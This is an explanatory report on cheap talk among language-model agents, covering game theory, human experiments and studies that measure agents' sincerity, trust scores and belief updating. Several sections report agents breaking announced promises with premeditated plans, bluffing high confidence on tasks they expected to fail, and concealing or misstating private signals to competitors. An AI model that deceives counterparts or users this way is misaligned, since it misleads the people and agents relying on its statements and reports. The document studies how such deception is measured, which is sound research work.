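# Cheap Talk Among Language-Model Agents: Sincerity, Trust Ratings and Belief Updating

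## What cheap talk is and how it is studied in language-model agents

In economics, cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and do not directly change anyone's payoff. "This is my final offer" and "I'll be there at eight" are usually cheap talk. Software agents built on large language models now send each other such messages. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, point to contract discussions and automated supplier negotiations as early uses. People who rely on these agents will want to know whether a message matches what the sender privately knows or plans, and what the receiver does with it.

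Suppose a seller agent offers a buyer agent a used laptop for 70. The laptop is either excellent and worth 100 to the buyer, or poor and worth 20. Only the seller has an inspection report. The seller gets 70 if the sale goes through and nothing otherwise. The seller writes, "It's in excellent condition."

That sentence is cheap talk because every payoff stays the same whether the seller writes it, writes the opposite or writes nothing. Money changes hands only if the buyer decides to buy. An enforceable warranty would be what economists call costly signalling, because it costs the seller more when the laptop is poor.

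Cheap talk can still affect payoffs, because listeners respond to it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this point in *Cheap Talk* against the popular view that nobody has a reason to tell the truth when talk is free. They also reject the view that communication reliably leads people to an efficient outcome. How much a listener can safely believe depends on how far the two sides' interests agree, which the models in the next section formalize. The same reasoning covers agents who meet again. If the buyer remembers a false claim and walks away next time, the claim was still cheap talk, because the seller's loss comes from the buyer's reaction and not from making the claim.

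Language models only partly fit the textbook economic model, in which the sender picks whichever message serves it best. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes the usual case, in which the sender is a language model that has not been trained in the game and writes in unrestricted natural language. Its earlier training presumably left it with habits concerning honesty, helpfulness and how salespeople talk that have little to do with the game's payoffs.

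### How experimenters build an agent

In this report, an agent is a language model prompted to act in a setting with others, with its own instructions and its own view of events. The model turns text into text and by default retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to contain almost everything that defines the seller's role. The same model can play both buyer and seller in the laptop sale. In the group discussions in *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), all ten participants run on the same base model.

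Sarker and colleagues write the recipe out for a negotiation among five parties. Each call to the model combines four ingredients:

- a private context, with the party's preferences, role and rules;
- the recent part of the public transcript;
- an instruction for the current move;
- in some conditions, a list of numbers saying how far the party trusts each of the others.

The model returns an action (a proposal or a vote), a public rationale, and private reasoning in what researchers call a scratchpad. The experimenters' program copies only the action and the rationale into the transcript that everyone reads.

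Other designs split a turn into several model calls. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent first writes a private plan, then publicly states what it will do, then chooses its action after reading everyone's statements. At the end of the round, all agents see all actions and payoffs, and each rates the others from 1 to 5. The program includes each agent's plan in that agent's later prompts, so an agent that breaks its word can see both its plan and its public statement when it does so.

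Small choices in the wording of prompts matter in this kind of experiment. The planning prompt asks the agent what action it intends to take and, separately, what it will say in public. This makes the two answers easy to compare, but it may also suggest to the agent that they are allowed to differ. The same prompts instruct the agent to maximise its own outcome, so the measured rate of dishonesty reflects that instruction as well as the model.

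The experimenter sees far more than any participant. While the buyer sees only a price and a sentence, the experimenter has the inspection report, both sets of instructions, the scratchpads and the plans. The experimenter can also pause the conversation and question one agent without the exchange entering the transcript. The section on measurements inside the model discusses whether a written plan reflects what the model actually computes. Shi and colleagues treat the plans in their study as self-reports.

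Most of the evidence comes from variations on this set-up. In some games, a speaker holds private information, announces an action or must coordinate with others. Other variations include repeated encounters with trust ratings, hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which a minority with secret roles misleads the majority, and group discussions of factual questions. Researchers also read models' internal activations and observe agents at work outside controlled experiments. Game theory and experiments with people come first because they supply the expectations for these studies.

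### What makes a statement sincere

A sincere statement matches something on the speaker's side. Researchers disagree, mostly without remarking on it, about what that something is.

A message can be compared with the speaker's private signal, meaning information about the state of the world that one agent has and the others lack. For the seller, this is the inspection report. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents in a market can write comments that their competitors read, and a separate language model classifies each public comment as truthfully revealing the agent's signal, avoiding disclosure of it, or stating the opposite. In *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), this step uses fixed rules instead of a language model to compare each agent's claims with a log of what that agent has encountered in a simulated world. Both papers compare messages with the information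 the speaker had, which may differ from the true state of the world.

A message can also be compared with the speaker's later action. Farrell and Rabin separate talk about private facts from talk about intentions, and only the latter allows this comparison. From here on, an announcement is an agent's public, non-binding statement of the action it will take, and promise-breaking is taking a different action, whatever the motive. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives an example from a fishing game in which one agent announced a catch of 1 fish and took 5. The comparison needs only those two numbers, but it cannot separate an agent that meant to deceive from one that changed its plan after hearing the others. A private plan written beforehand helps distinguish the two. If the plan already included breaking the promise, the term is stated premeditation.

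The remaining standard of comparison is the speaker's private answer, which is its reply to a question asked separately and hidden from the other agents. Huang and colleagues ask each ordinary participant the factual question under discussion before the talk begins and after every round, and compare the reply with the stance the participant takes in the chat. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies a similar idea to single models. A prompt first pressures the model to say something false, and the experimenters then ask about the same proposition three times without the pressure.

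Private answers also have weaknesses. They may shift with the wording of the question. The timing of the question matters too. Huang and colleagues ask between rounds, so an agent that spoke early in a round may have read several more messages by the time it answers.

Suppose the seller adds a promise: "It's in excellent condition, and I'll refund you if you disagree." The buyer disagrees and asks for the money back. The table compares the claim about quality with the signal and the private answer, and compares the promise with what the seller later does.

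| What happens | Private signal | Later action | Private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report reads "poor"; seller pays the refund; asked in private, it answers "poor" | fails | passes | fails |
| Report reads "excellent"; seller refuses the refund; asked in private, it answers "excellent" | passes | fails | passes |
| Report reads "poor"; seller pays the refund; asked in private, it answers "excellent" | fails | passes | passes |

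The case in the last row is plausible for a language model. By the time the seller gets the hidden question, its prompt may contain a page of its own sales talk, and it bases its answer on that page.

So "the agents were honest 80 per cent of the time" means little until one knows which comparison produced the number.

### Mistakes, lies and misleading truths

On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it. The statement does not have to be false. A seller whose inspection report reads "poor" lies by claiming the laptop is "excellent", even if the report was wrong and the laptop is excellent. If the inspector mistakenly rated a poor laptop "excellent", the seller who repeats that rating has said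 something false but sincere.

Not every deception involves a lie. "Nobody has ever returned this laptop" may be true of a laptop that nobody has bought. Philosophers call this use of a true statement to mislead "paltering". Saying nothing about a cracked hinge is not a lie on the traditional definition either, though it may cost the buyer just as much. A study that counts only false statements will miss both. Shi makes the same observation about agents that share information with some counterparts and withhold it from others.

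Language models also hallucinate, which means they produce plausible statements without any basis. This error doesn't closely resemble the inspector's slip. A seller agent without any report might still describe the battery in detail. Its private context would neither support nor contradict the description, so the description wouldn't fit well into a classification with only two categories, "true to the signal" and "opposite of the signal".

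The traditional definition of lying also fits agents badly because it requires a belief and an intention, and whether a language model has either is disputed. Taken literally, it even implies that a speaker cannot lie to anything it takes for a machine. Experimenters therefore use substitutes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief and intention by behaviour alone. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. An experimenter can apply this to the seller by fixing the buyer's decision so that it no longer depends on the message. If the seller now reports the condition honestly, getting the sale was the reason for the exaggeration. If it still writes "excellent", the exaggeration was probably a mistake or a habit of phrasing.

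### Beliefs and how a message moves them

In these experiments, a listener's belief is something the agent reports, either a probability or simply an answer to a question. Huang and colleagues record private answers and are careful to reserve the word "belief" for what those answers are supposed to reflect.

The prior is the probability an agent gives a claim before a message, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The belief shift is the change the message causes. Suppose the buyer starts with a 50 per cent prior that a laptop is excellent. It assumes that every seller with an excellent laptop says so, and that half the sellers with a poor one make the same claim. Out of 100 sellers, 50 then make the claim truthfully and 25 falsely, so the claim is true in 50 of 75 cases. The buyer's posterior is two thirds, a belief shift of about 17 percentage points.

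This is enough to change the buyer's decision. The laptop is worth 60 to the buyer on average if the chance that it is excellent is 50 per cent, which is less than the price of 70, but a little over 73 if the chance is two thirds. If the buyer supposes that *every* seller claims excellence, however, the message does not change its estimate.

To measure the shift, an experimenter has to ask the same question before and after the message and rule out other causes of the change. Another agent may have spoken in between, or repeating the question may have changed the answer. Comparing runs with and without the message controls for most of these effects.

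### What trust refers to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* separates trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the person trusted. It also describes trust as usually having three parts: A trusts B *to do X*. The buyer might trust the seller to ship on time but not to describe the goods accurately. Trust involves relying on both competence and willingness, so a seller with a broken testing kit can be willing to tell the truth and still be a poor source. Most philosophers think trust also requires something beyond reliance, such as the possibility of betrayal. The experiments with agents don't address this further requirement, and use "trust" in three less demanding senses.

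One measure is a trust score, a number an agent gives another agent for reliability on a scale the experimenter sets. Sarker and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 and score each direction separately, since agent A may trust B more than B trusts A. Shi and colleagues use a five-point scale, where 1 means the agent will definitely defect or lie and 5 means it reliably follows through. An agent that openly announces a selfish action and then takes it seems to fit both 1 and 5, because it defects but does what it said it would.

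Trust can also mean reliance that shows in what an agent does, as when the buyer pays or a negotiator votes for a deal because of who proposed it. But actions also have other causes. At a price of 15, the buyer should take the laptop whatever it thinks of the seller, since even a poor laptop is worth 20. An agent may also hold a trust score without acting on it. Sarker and colleagues measure whether agents act on their scores, and vary how much guidance they get on using them.

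The third is the weight an agent's beliefs give to a source. In the example above, the buyer thought the claim twice as likely from a seller with a good laptop as from one with a poor laptop, so the message doubled its odds from 1:1 to 2:1. If it had trusted the seller more, it would have raised its odds by a larger factor. This weight is different from the belief shift, which also depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. A buyer who was already 95 per cent sure the laptop was good would also double its odds on the same message, but its belief would rise only to about 97 per cent. A small shift therefore doesn't show on its own that the buyer gave the message little weight.

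## What game theory and human experiments lead one to expect

### How much a biased speaker can convey

The laptop seller wants a sale whatever the inspection report says, but most advisers are less one-sided. A client can still learn from a consultant who wants them to spend a little more than they should. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such a speaker can convey. In the model, a sender learns the state of the world and sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

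In the usual worked example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The state could be the right budget for a project, in millions. The client's loss is the squared distance between what it spends and the right budget. The consultant's loss is the squared distance between what the client spends and the consultant's preferred budget, which is the right budget plus a bias, b. If b = 0.1 and the right budget is 0.5, the consultant wants the client to spend 0.6.

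Exact honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the client believed every figure, the consultant would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. A client who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the consultant would then say 0.7.

Vaguer language is more credible. Suppose the consultant says only "low" or "high", and the client takes "low" to mean a budget below 0.3. The client then spends the midpoint of the indicated range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the right budget is exactly 0.3, the consultant would like the client to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers the result of "low" when the right budget is smaller and the result of "high" when it is larger, so it has no reason to misuse either word.

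The split at 0.3 comes from that indifference. For a split at x, the two actions are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and the consultant's ideal at the split is x + b. Setting the distances equal gives

(x + b) − x/2 = (1 + x)/2 − (x + b), so x = 1/2 − 2b.

With more than two messages, the same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Three intervals would have to add up to more than 1.2, but the range is only 1, so this consultant can use at most two messages. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals don't fit.

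A client who learns nothing spends 0.5 and has an average loss of about 0.083. Hearing "low" or "high" reduces that loss to about 0.031. The consultant's average loss falls by the same amount, because it is always the client's plus b². The consultant would do better still if it could bind itself to complete honesty, so the client's suspicion hurts the consultant too.

The client may also ignore the consultant and spend 0.5. The consultant then loses nothing by picking words at random, and if the words are random, the client is right to ignore them. This outcome is called babbling. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, every cheap-talk game has such an outcome, and some have no other, for instance when the sender always wants the same action, as a one-off laptop seller who cares only about the sale does. The theory thus gives the most that a biased speaker can convey, but doesn't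 predict that the two sides will reach that maximum.

### When an announcement deserves belief

Statements about one's own future actions raise a different problem, because the speaker can still choose whether to make them true. Farrell and Rabin call an announcement self-committing if the speaker, once believed, does best by carrying it out. They call it self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when it intends to do what it announced.

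Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise can meet the self-committing condition and still give the listener no information. His example is a version of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Ann's payoffs are listed first below, followed by Bob's.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
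| Ann hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Ann hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Ann tells Bob she will hunt stag. If he believes her, he hunts stag too, and she then gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so her promise is self-committing. But suppose Ann has already decided to hunt hare. She gets 8 if Bob hunts stag and 7 if he doesn't, so she still wants him to believe her. She would say "stag" in either case, so her message gives Bob no information. Hunting stag is also risky for Bob, because it is his better choice only if he thinks the chance that Ann will do the same is at least seven in eight.

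If the 8s were 6s, Ann would want Bob to hunt hare whenever she planned to hunt hare herself, so she would have no reason to lie about her plan.

Promises are less credible in the fishing game than in the Stag Hunt. When a player does better by taking more fish whatever the others do, a promise to take few isn't even self-committing, and in a one-off game the others should disregard it.

Some players may also be beyond persuasion. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, two groups play a Stag Hunt in which "bad" types always choose conflict. Reassurance works only if it costs enough that bad types don't copy it, but not so much that nobody sends it. Cheap talk conveys nothing in their basic model. They contrast this with an arms-race model by Baliga and Sjöström, in which cheap talk helps a great deal if such players are rare.

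Experiments with people partly support Aumann. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton found that agreements were fragile in games where each player strictly prefers one choice by the opponent, as Ann does. Even informative messages didn't always bring players to the outcome best for both. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the same conjecture and found strong coordination when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action.

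The order of deciding and speaking matters for experiments with agents. Aumann's reasoning applies most strongly to a speaker who has already decided, and the agents in Shi and colleagues' experiments write a private plan before they announce anything. If agents behave like the human subjects, asking for the plan first may make their announcements less reliable.

### What repetition and reputation add

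Suppose the laptop seller can come back each week and half its laptops are excellent. The buyer buys whenever the seller says "excellent", but never again after catching a lie. An honest seller earns 35 a week on average. Lying about a poor laptop brings in 70 today but forfeits every later sale. If each week is followed by another with probability d, those later sales are worth 35d/(1 − d) on average. This is more than 70 when d is above two thirds, so the seller then earns more by being honest.

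The buyer can credibly threaten to ignore the seller's claims after a lie, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the buyer ignores them. The buyer would then value a laptop of unknown quality at 60 and refuse to pay 70.

The prospect of future sales cannot keep a seller honest if both sides know which week is the last. In that week the seller has no future sales to protect, so the buyer ignores its claim. The seller then has no reason to protect its credibility the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, avoided this result by making the receiver (here, the buyer) unsure what kind of sender it faces. According to the summary in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a sender may then communicate more honestly for a time to build credibility.

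In the laptop example, suppose the buyer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the seller is honest by nature. In the final week, a purely selfish seller calls every laptop excellent. A claim of excellence is then true with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.625, and a laptop with that chance of being excellent is worth exactly 70. The buyer is therefore just willing to buy, which gives the selfish seller a reason to protect its reputation until the final sale. If that sale is ten times as large as the others, the selfish seller keeps its record clean by admitting when an earlier laptop is poor, then lies in the final week, when a lie earns the most.

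Reputation can discourage lying only if lies also leave evidence. Arghal and colleagues study a game in which an AI agent reports its confidence in doing a task, and a user decides whether to pay the agent to do it. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report was honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so bluffing would not hurt the agent's reputation for honesty. The user also sees a result only after delegating the task, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by reporting low confidence and being turned down.

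### Turning a track record into a number

A buyer can estimate how likely a partner is to keep its next promise from the number it has kept and broken. If the partner has kept k promises and broken m, a simple estimate is (k + 1)/(k + m + 2). This gives 0.5 for a partner with no record and 5/7, or about 0.71, for one that has kept four promises and broken one. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every possible rate of promise-keeping is equally likely. Without them, a partner that had kept its only promise would get 100 per cent.

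An agent given only a partner's score, and not the counts of kept and broken promises behind it, can't tell how much new evidence should change that score. A partner with 40 promises kept and 10 broken scores about 0.79, not far from the 0.71 of a partner with four kept and one broken. One more broken promise lowers the first score only to 0.77, but lowers the second to 0.63.

Simple counting is also vulnerable to Sobel's patient liar, who can keep ten small promises and have a score of 0.92 just before breaking a large one. Weighting promises by their stakes would help, but the listener would then need to know the stakes.

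### What to make of an accusation

Often a listener has no record to count, only one agent's word about another. Suppose a listener puts the chance that a certain player is guilty at 0.3, and then someone accuses that player. Honest accusers make mistakes, accusing a guilty player 60 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent of the time. Deceptive accusers shield the guilty, accusing a guilty player 10 per cent of the time and an innocent one 40 per cent of the time. Assume for now that the accuser's honesty is independent of the target's guilt.

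If the listener thinks the accuser is honest with probability 0.8, a guilty target would draw this accusation with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. An innocent one would draw it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives

0.3 × 0.50 / (0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.24) ≈ 0.47.

| Chance that the accuser is honest | Accusation if target is guilty | Accusation if target is innocent | Suspicion afterwards |
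|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

When the listener distrusts the accuser, suspicion of the target should fall from 0.30 to 0.19, because the accuser probably shields the guilty. The accusation should leave suspicion unchanged when the accuser's honesty is about 0.43.

The accusation itself should hardly change a listener's trust in the accuser. Honest accusers make this accusation 32 per cent of the time and deceptive ones 31 per cent, so trust moves from 0.80 to about 0.805. Trust should change once the facts come out, rising to 0.96 if the target proves guilty and falling to 0.67 if the target proves innocent. A listener who trusts the accuser much more or less as soon as the accusation arrives is relying on something other than these rates.

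The independence assumption is a simplification, because in a game with a fixed number of hidden wolves, learning that the accuser is a wolf makes every other player slightly less likely to be one. The section on hidden-role games covers how language models respond to accusations in practice.

### When moving too little is reasonable

The accusation example is a case of a more general rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) considers a listener who only partly believes what it has been told about a source's reliability. The listener gives weight t, its trust, to the source working as described and weight 1 − t to some other process having produced the message, then applies Bayes' rule to the blend of the two. In the table above, t is 0.8 or 0.2 and the other process is the deceptive accuser.

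If the alternative process is pure noise, this listener's beliefs always move less than those of someone who takes the source at its word. Psychologists have found this under-reaction, which they call conservatism, in many experiments, and it is usually considered an error. Noor and Yang show that it can be a correct response to doubt about the source. Their model also allows beliefs to move in the opposite direction to the message, as with the distrusted accuser.

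They offer a way to tell doubt from faulty reasoning. Under complete trust, only the ratio between the chances of a message in each state should matter, not how rare the message is. With doubt, rarity matters too. In their example, a relative texts to ask for money half the time when in need and a tenth of the time otherwise, while an acquaintance does so at a tenth of those rates. The ratio is five to one for both. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the text comes from a scammer, who always asks. Starting from a 10 per cent chance of real need, a trusting reader raises the estimate to 36 per cent in both cases. A reader who allows for scams raises it to 29 per cent for the relative but only 15 per cent for the acquaintance, whose genuine requests are rarer, making any request more likely to be a scam.

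Bayesian updating can also produce what looks like bias in favour of one's own opinion. Suppose a listener is 95 per cent sure of a claim and hears from a source that is said to be right nine times in ten. The listener thinks there is a 0.80 probability that this description is accurate, and otherwise expects the source to be right only half the time. If the source contradicts the claim, the listener's trust in the description drops from 0.80 to 0.53. If the source agrees, it rises to 0.87. Two listeners with opposite opinions will therefore come to trust opposite sources, even though both follow Bayes' rule.

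An agent that changes its belief half as much as a message's stated reliability implies may be reasoning badly, or it may doubt that figure. A single measured change can't show which, so an experimenter has to vary either how rare the message is or the agent's reasons for doubt.

### A simulated society of gossips

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) combines counting with accusation. Its agents are simple programs that use no language model. They talk in pairs, always about how honest some agent is, and each tells the truth at a fixed rate. For every other agent they store two numbers, which work like counts of honest and dishonest statements. Counts of 0 and 3 give a reputation of 0.2, and counts of 3 and 0 give 0.8, as in the formula above. Most agents also "blush" when telling 10 per cent of their lies, which reveals the lie. The paper doesn't class the messages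 as cheap talk, partly because chances to speak are scarce.

Honesty was a poor way to earn a good reputation. Over 100 runs with three agents, the most honest one told the truth 97 per cent of the time but had an average reputation of only about 0.65. Its reputation tended to settle near either 0.93 or 0.33. It repeatedly contradicted what the others believed, and they took the contradictions for lies. The least honest agent's average reputation doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4, when the experimenters made it lie in every message, because it could no longer make the occasional truthful remark about itself that would have exposed it.

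Distrust of surprising claims also had a weakness. In a separate set of runs, one agent only praised its own honesty, in extreme terms. Sceptical listeners trusted it less at first. But each listener judged what was surprising by its last ten messages, so after five rounds the extreme claims no longer seemed unusual. The agent's reputation then rose, and the listener that had been most sceptical at the start changed its view the most.

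Some of this follows from how the agents store beliefs. After an accusation, a careful listener should believe that the target is probably guilty if the accuser is honest, and probably innocent if not. A separate score for each agent can't record that link. The Enßlin agents lose it at every update, which makes them vulnerable to rumour. When experiments give a language model a list of trust scores, the list omits the link too, although the model may still have the transcript to work from. Many of the simulation's other rules were ad hoc, by its authors' own account, so its percentages are weak evidence about any real group.

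### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran the Crawford–Sobel game with people. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Depending on the treatment, the sender wanted an action 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 above the state. Full honesty is an equilibrium when this gap is 0.5, but when it is 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, where messages carry no information and receivers should pick 5 whatever they hear.

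As the theory predicts, messages conveyed less information when the bias was larger. But senders consistently revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Cai and Wang attribute much of this to limited reasoning. In their account, people start from the literal truth and think only a step or two ahead, so a sender exaggerates a little and a receiver discounts a little.

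Some people also seem to dislike lying itself. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, Gneezy (2005) had one player tell a second which of two options would pay the second player more. The second player, who had no other information, then chose an option.

| Gain to the sender from a successful lie | Loss to the receiver | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

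About 78 per cent of receivers followed the advice, so lying usually worked. Senders considered both their own gain and the harm to the receiver. Generosity doesn't fully explain why some chose not to lie. When other participants simply chose between the same pairs of payments, without sending a message, 66, 42 and 90 per cent took the selfish option, far more than the shares of senders who lied. These results may miss some deception, because a sender who expects to be disbelieved can mislead by telling the truth.

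Even a weak aversion to lying changes what theory predicts. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) studies a sender who wants the receiver's estimate of the state to be as high as possible, but whose disutility from lying grows with the square of the exaggeration. In the simplest version, messages can express the state exactly, and the sender exaggerates by 1/c, where c measures the strength of the aversion. A receiver who knows c subtracts 1/c and recovers the truth, even though every message is false. This also requires that the sender's claims have no upper limit.

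### What carries over to a pretrained model

The theory's exact predictions describe equilibria, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, but players still have to reach them. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan had two programs play the Crawford–Sobel game many times, one as sender and one as receiver, using messages that had no meaning at the outset. The programs learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had earned them reward. They settled close to equilibrium, and the sender's messages were less informative when its bias was larger. At middling levels of bias, the messages conveyed about as much information as the best or second-best equilibrium permits.

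A pretrained language model asked to play the consultant has had none of that practice, so there is little reason to expect it to divide budgets at 0.3. Babbling also seems an unlikely starting point, since "low" and "high" already mean something to both sides. Cai and Wang's participants are probably a better guide, because they too came to the game with a language and a habit of using it literally. Their example suggests that speakers will be more truthful, and listeners more trusting, than the incentives justify. Training for honesty may work like a lying cost, but its size is unknown and may vary with the wording of the prompt, so a listener couldn't simply correct for the exaggeration.

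The predictions are more likely to hold in direction than in size. If a model takes account of the payoffs described in its prompt, its messages should become less informative as interests diverge, and its promises should be less reliable when breaking them would raise its payoff. Reputation should matter only if the prompt contains the history and gives the agent some reason to consider later rounds. Famous games such as the Stag Hunt are probably in a model's training data, so the model may repeat the textbook answer, and a good result in those games is weak evidence that it has worked through the incentives.

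Bayes' rule gives a standard for language models rather than a prediction of what they will do. It determines what a listener with given assumptions should conclude. Researchers can compare a model's answer with that conclusion, provided the experiment fixes the assumptions.

Arghal and colleagues directly compared a language model's behaviour with the equilibrium prediction. They put the model in the role of the agent reporting its confidence and told it its true probability of success, so that ignorance couldn't explain a false report. It bluffed, claiming high confidence, on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This was less than theory predicts in the conditions where a selfish agent should always bluff. The model also bluffed more when the prompt gave more weight to immediate income. Theory predicts this change when the agent's reputation is fragile but not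 when it is secure, and the model made it in both cases. It seems to have underestimated both how ready the user was to delegate and how much its reputation could withstand.

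## Experiments in which the speaker holds private information

Checking a claim against the speaker's private signal sounds simple, but experimenters first have to decide what a message in ordinary language claims.

### An adviser with a known bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* gives language models the role of the consultant in the previous section. The prompt gives the model the state to six decimal places, its bias, and both sides' payoff formulas. The model then sends one short message without explanation.

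The researchers fixed the design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before answering. Each model faced the same 200 states at every level of bias and under each prompt. Llama broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its output, so the researchers excluded it from the pooled results.

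No agent played the receiver. The researchers trained a statistical program on a sample of messages and their true states to estimate the state from a message, then tested it on the remaining messages. To score informativeness, they divided the range of states into 20 equal bands and calculated what fraction of the uncertainty about the correct band a message removed. A score of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling.

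| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts and as happens with people. But the models revealed far more information than the theory allows, 4.5 times as much at the largest bias. They typically sent a bare number equal to the state plus the bias, rather than vague language. If the state was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, the message was "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports fell within 0.002 of this sum.

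A receiver who has learned the rule can subtract the bias and recover the state, so a constant shift would lose no information. The decline in the last column therefore presumably comes from messages that departed from the rule, perhaps because some models wouldn't send values above 1.

### Informative but not true

Whenever the bias was above zero, most of these messages were false if read as reports of the state. An adviser who always adds 0.12 scores as well on informativeness as one who tells the truth, so the 0.82 in the table is not an honesty rate.

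Whether "0.62" is a lie also depends on what the number means. The prompt asks for a message to someone who is about to choose an action, so the message may mean "choose 0.62", which would be an honest request rather than a false report. Requiring the message to be a full sentence about the state would remove the ambiguity.

The paper concludes that the reasoning models are capable of strategic vagueness but have no propensity for it. When a prompt told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, they named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. Without the hint, none of the reasoning models used the intervals. Not using them also gave the sender a higher payoff, since the program could undo a constant shift. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss was about 0.014 with full revelation and would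 have been 0.050 in the equilibrium.

The conclusion about propensity seems too generous. Reporting the state plus the bias is what a selfish sender should do if it expects the receiver to take the number at face value. The consultant did the same before the client learned to subtract the bias. The prompt doesn't specify whether the receiver knows the bias, so a model that treated the receiver as trusting was already responding to its incentives. Telling the sender "the receiver knows your bias" would help separate the two explanations.

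The evidence of capability is also limited. In a control condition, the researchers asked for two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the request to any notable extent, stating an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 per cent and otherwise complied, using labels such as "Interval 9". It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.5 worked out the intervals in the earlier condition or applied a textbook formula to whatever number the prompt supplied.

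### Traders who each know part of the answer

Unlike the adviser, who had to send something, the speakers in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* can avoid the subject. Three agents trade on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits will exceed a million. The answer depends on three facts, such as whether sales in country A will exceed a million, each equally likely to be true or false. A "Yes" share pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. An automated market maker raises the price as agents buy. An agent that cares only about the current round does best by trading until the price equals its estimate of the probability that the answer is yes.

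In the easiest of four versions, each trader is told whether one of three statements is true, and the answer is yes if at least two are true. If the first trader's statement is true, it should push the price to 0.75. The next trader can infer from that price that the first statement is true and, if its own is also true, push the price to 1. In the hardest version, each trader is told whether two of the three statements are true, and the answer is yes only if exactly two of the three are true.

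On each turn an agent trades and writes a private justification, which it can read on later turns. In half the markets it also posts a public comment. Comments are cheap talk, but an agent that intends to trade again has a reason not to reveal its fact, because it can't profit from the fact once the price reflects it. The main runs, in January 2026, covered 3,500 markets and eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

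Private justifications averaged about 84 words and public comments 40. This gap is weak evidence of concealment, since people also write less in public than in their notes. The language-model judge's labels are better evidence. The analysis places these labels on a single scale, from revealing through withholding to lying, and estimates which factors shift comments along it. The results are therefore reported as changes in odds, not as the percentage of comments that were lies.

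The largest changes in concealment came from the version of the game and from telling agents about earlier results. The odds of a more concealing comment were between 2.5 and 3.9 times as high in the other versions as in the easiest one. The second-easiest version produced more concealment than the second-hardest, possibly because one trader in it had a valuable secret, a fact that settled the answer by itself.

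In about half the markets, the prompt summarised findings from the earlier ones. The odds of a more concealing comment were about 2.4 times as high in these markets. If half of all comments revealed the signal without the summary, roughly 30 per cent would do so with it. The summary included the finding that public comments have no effect on accuracy, from which an agent might reasonably conclude that informative comments aren't worth writing. But it also listed each trader's score on an intelligence index and the most profitable position in the trading order, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. These markets also ran after the others, although with the same model versions.

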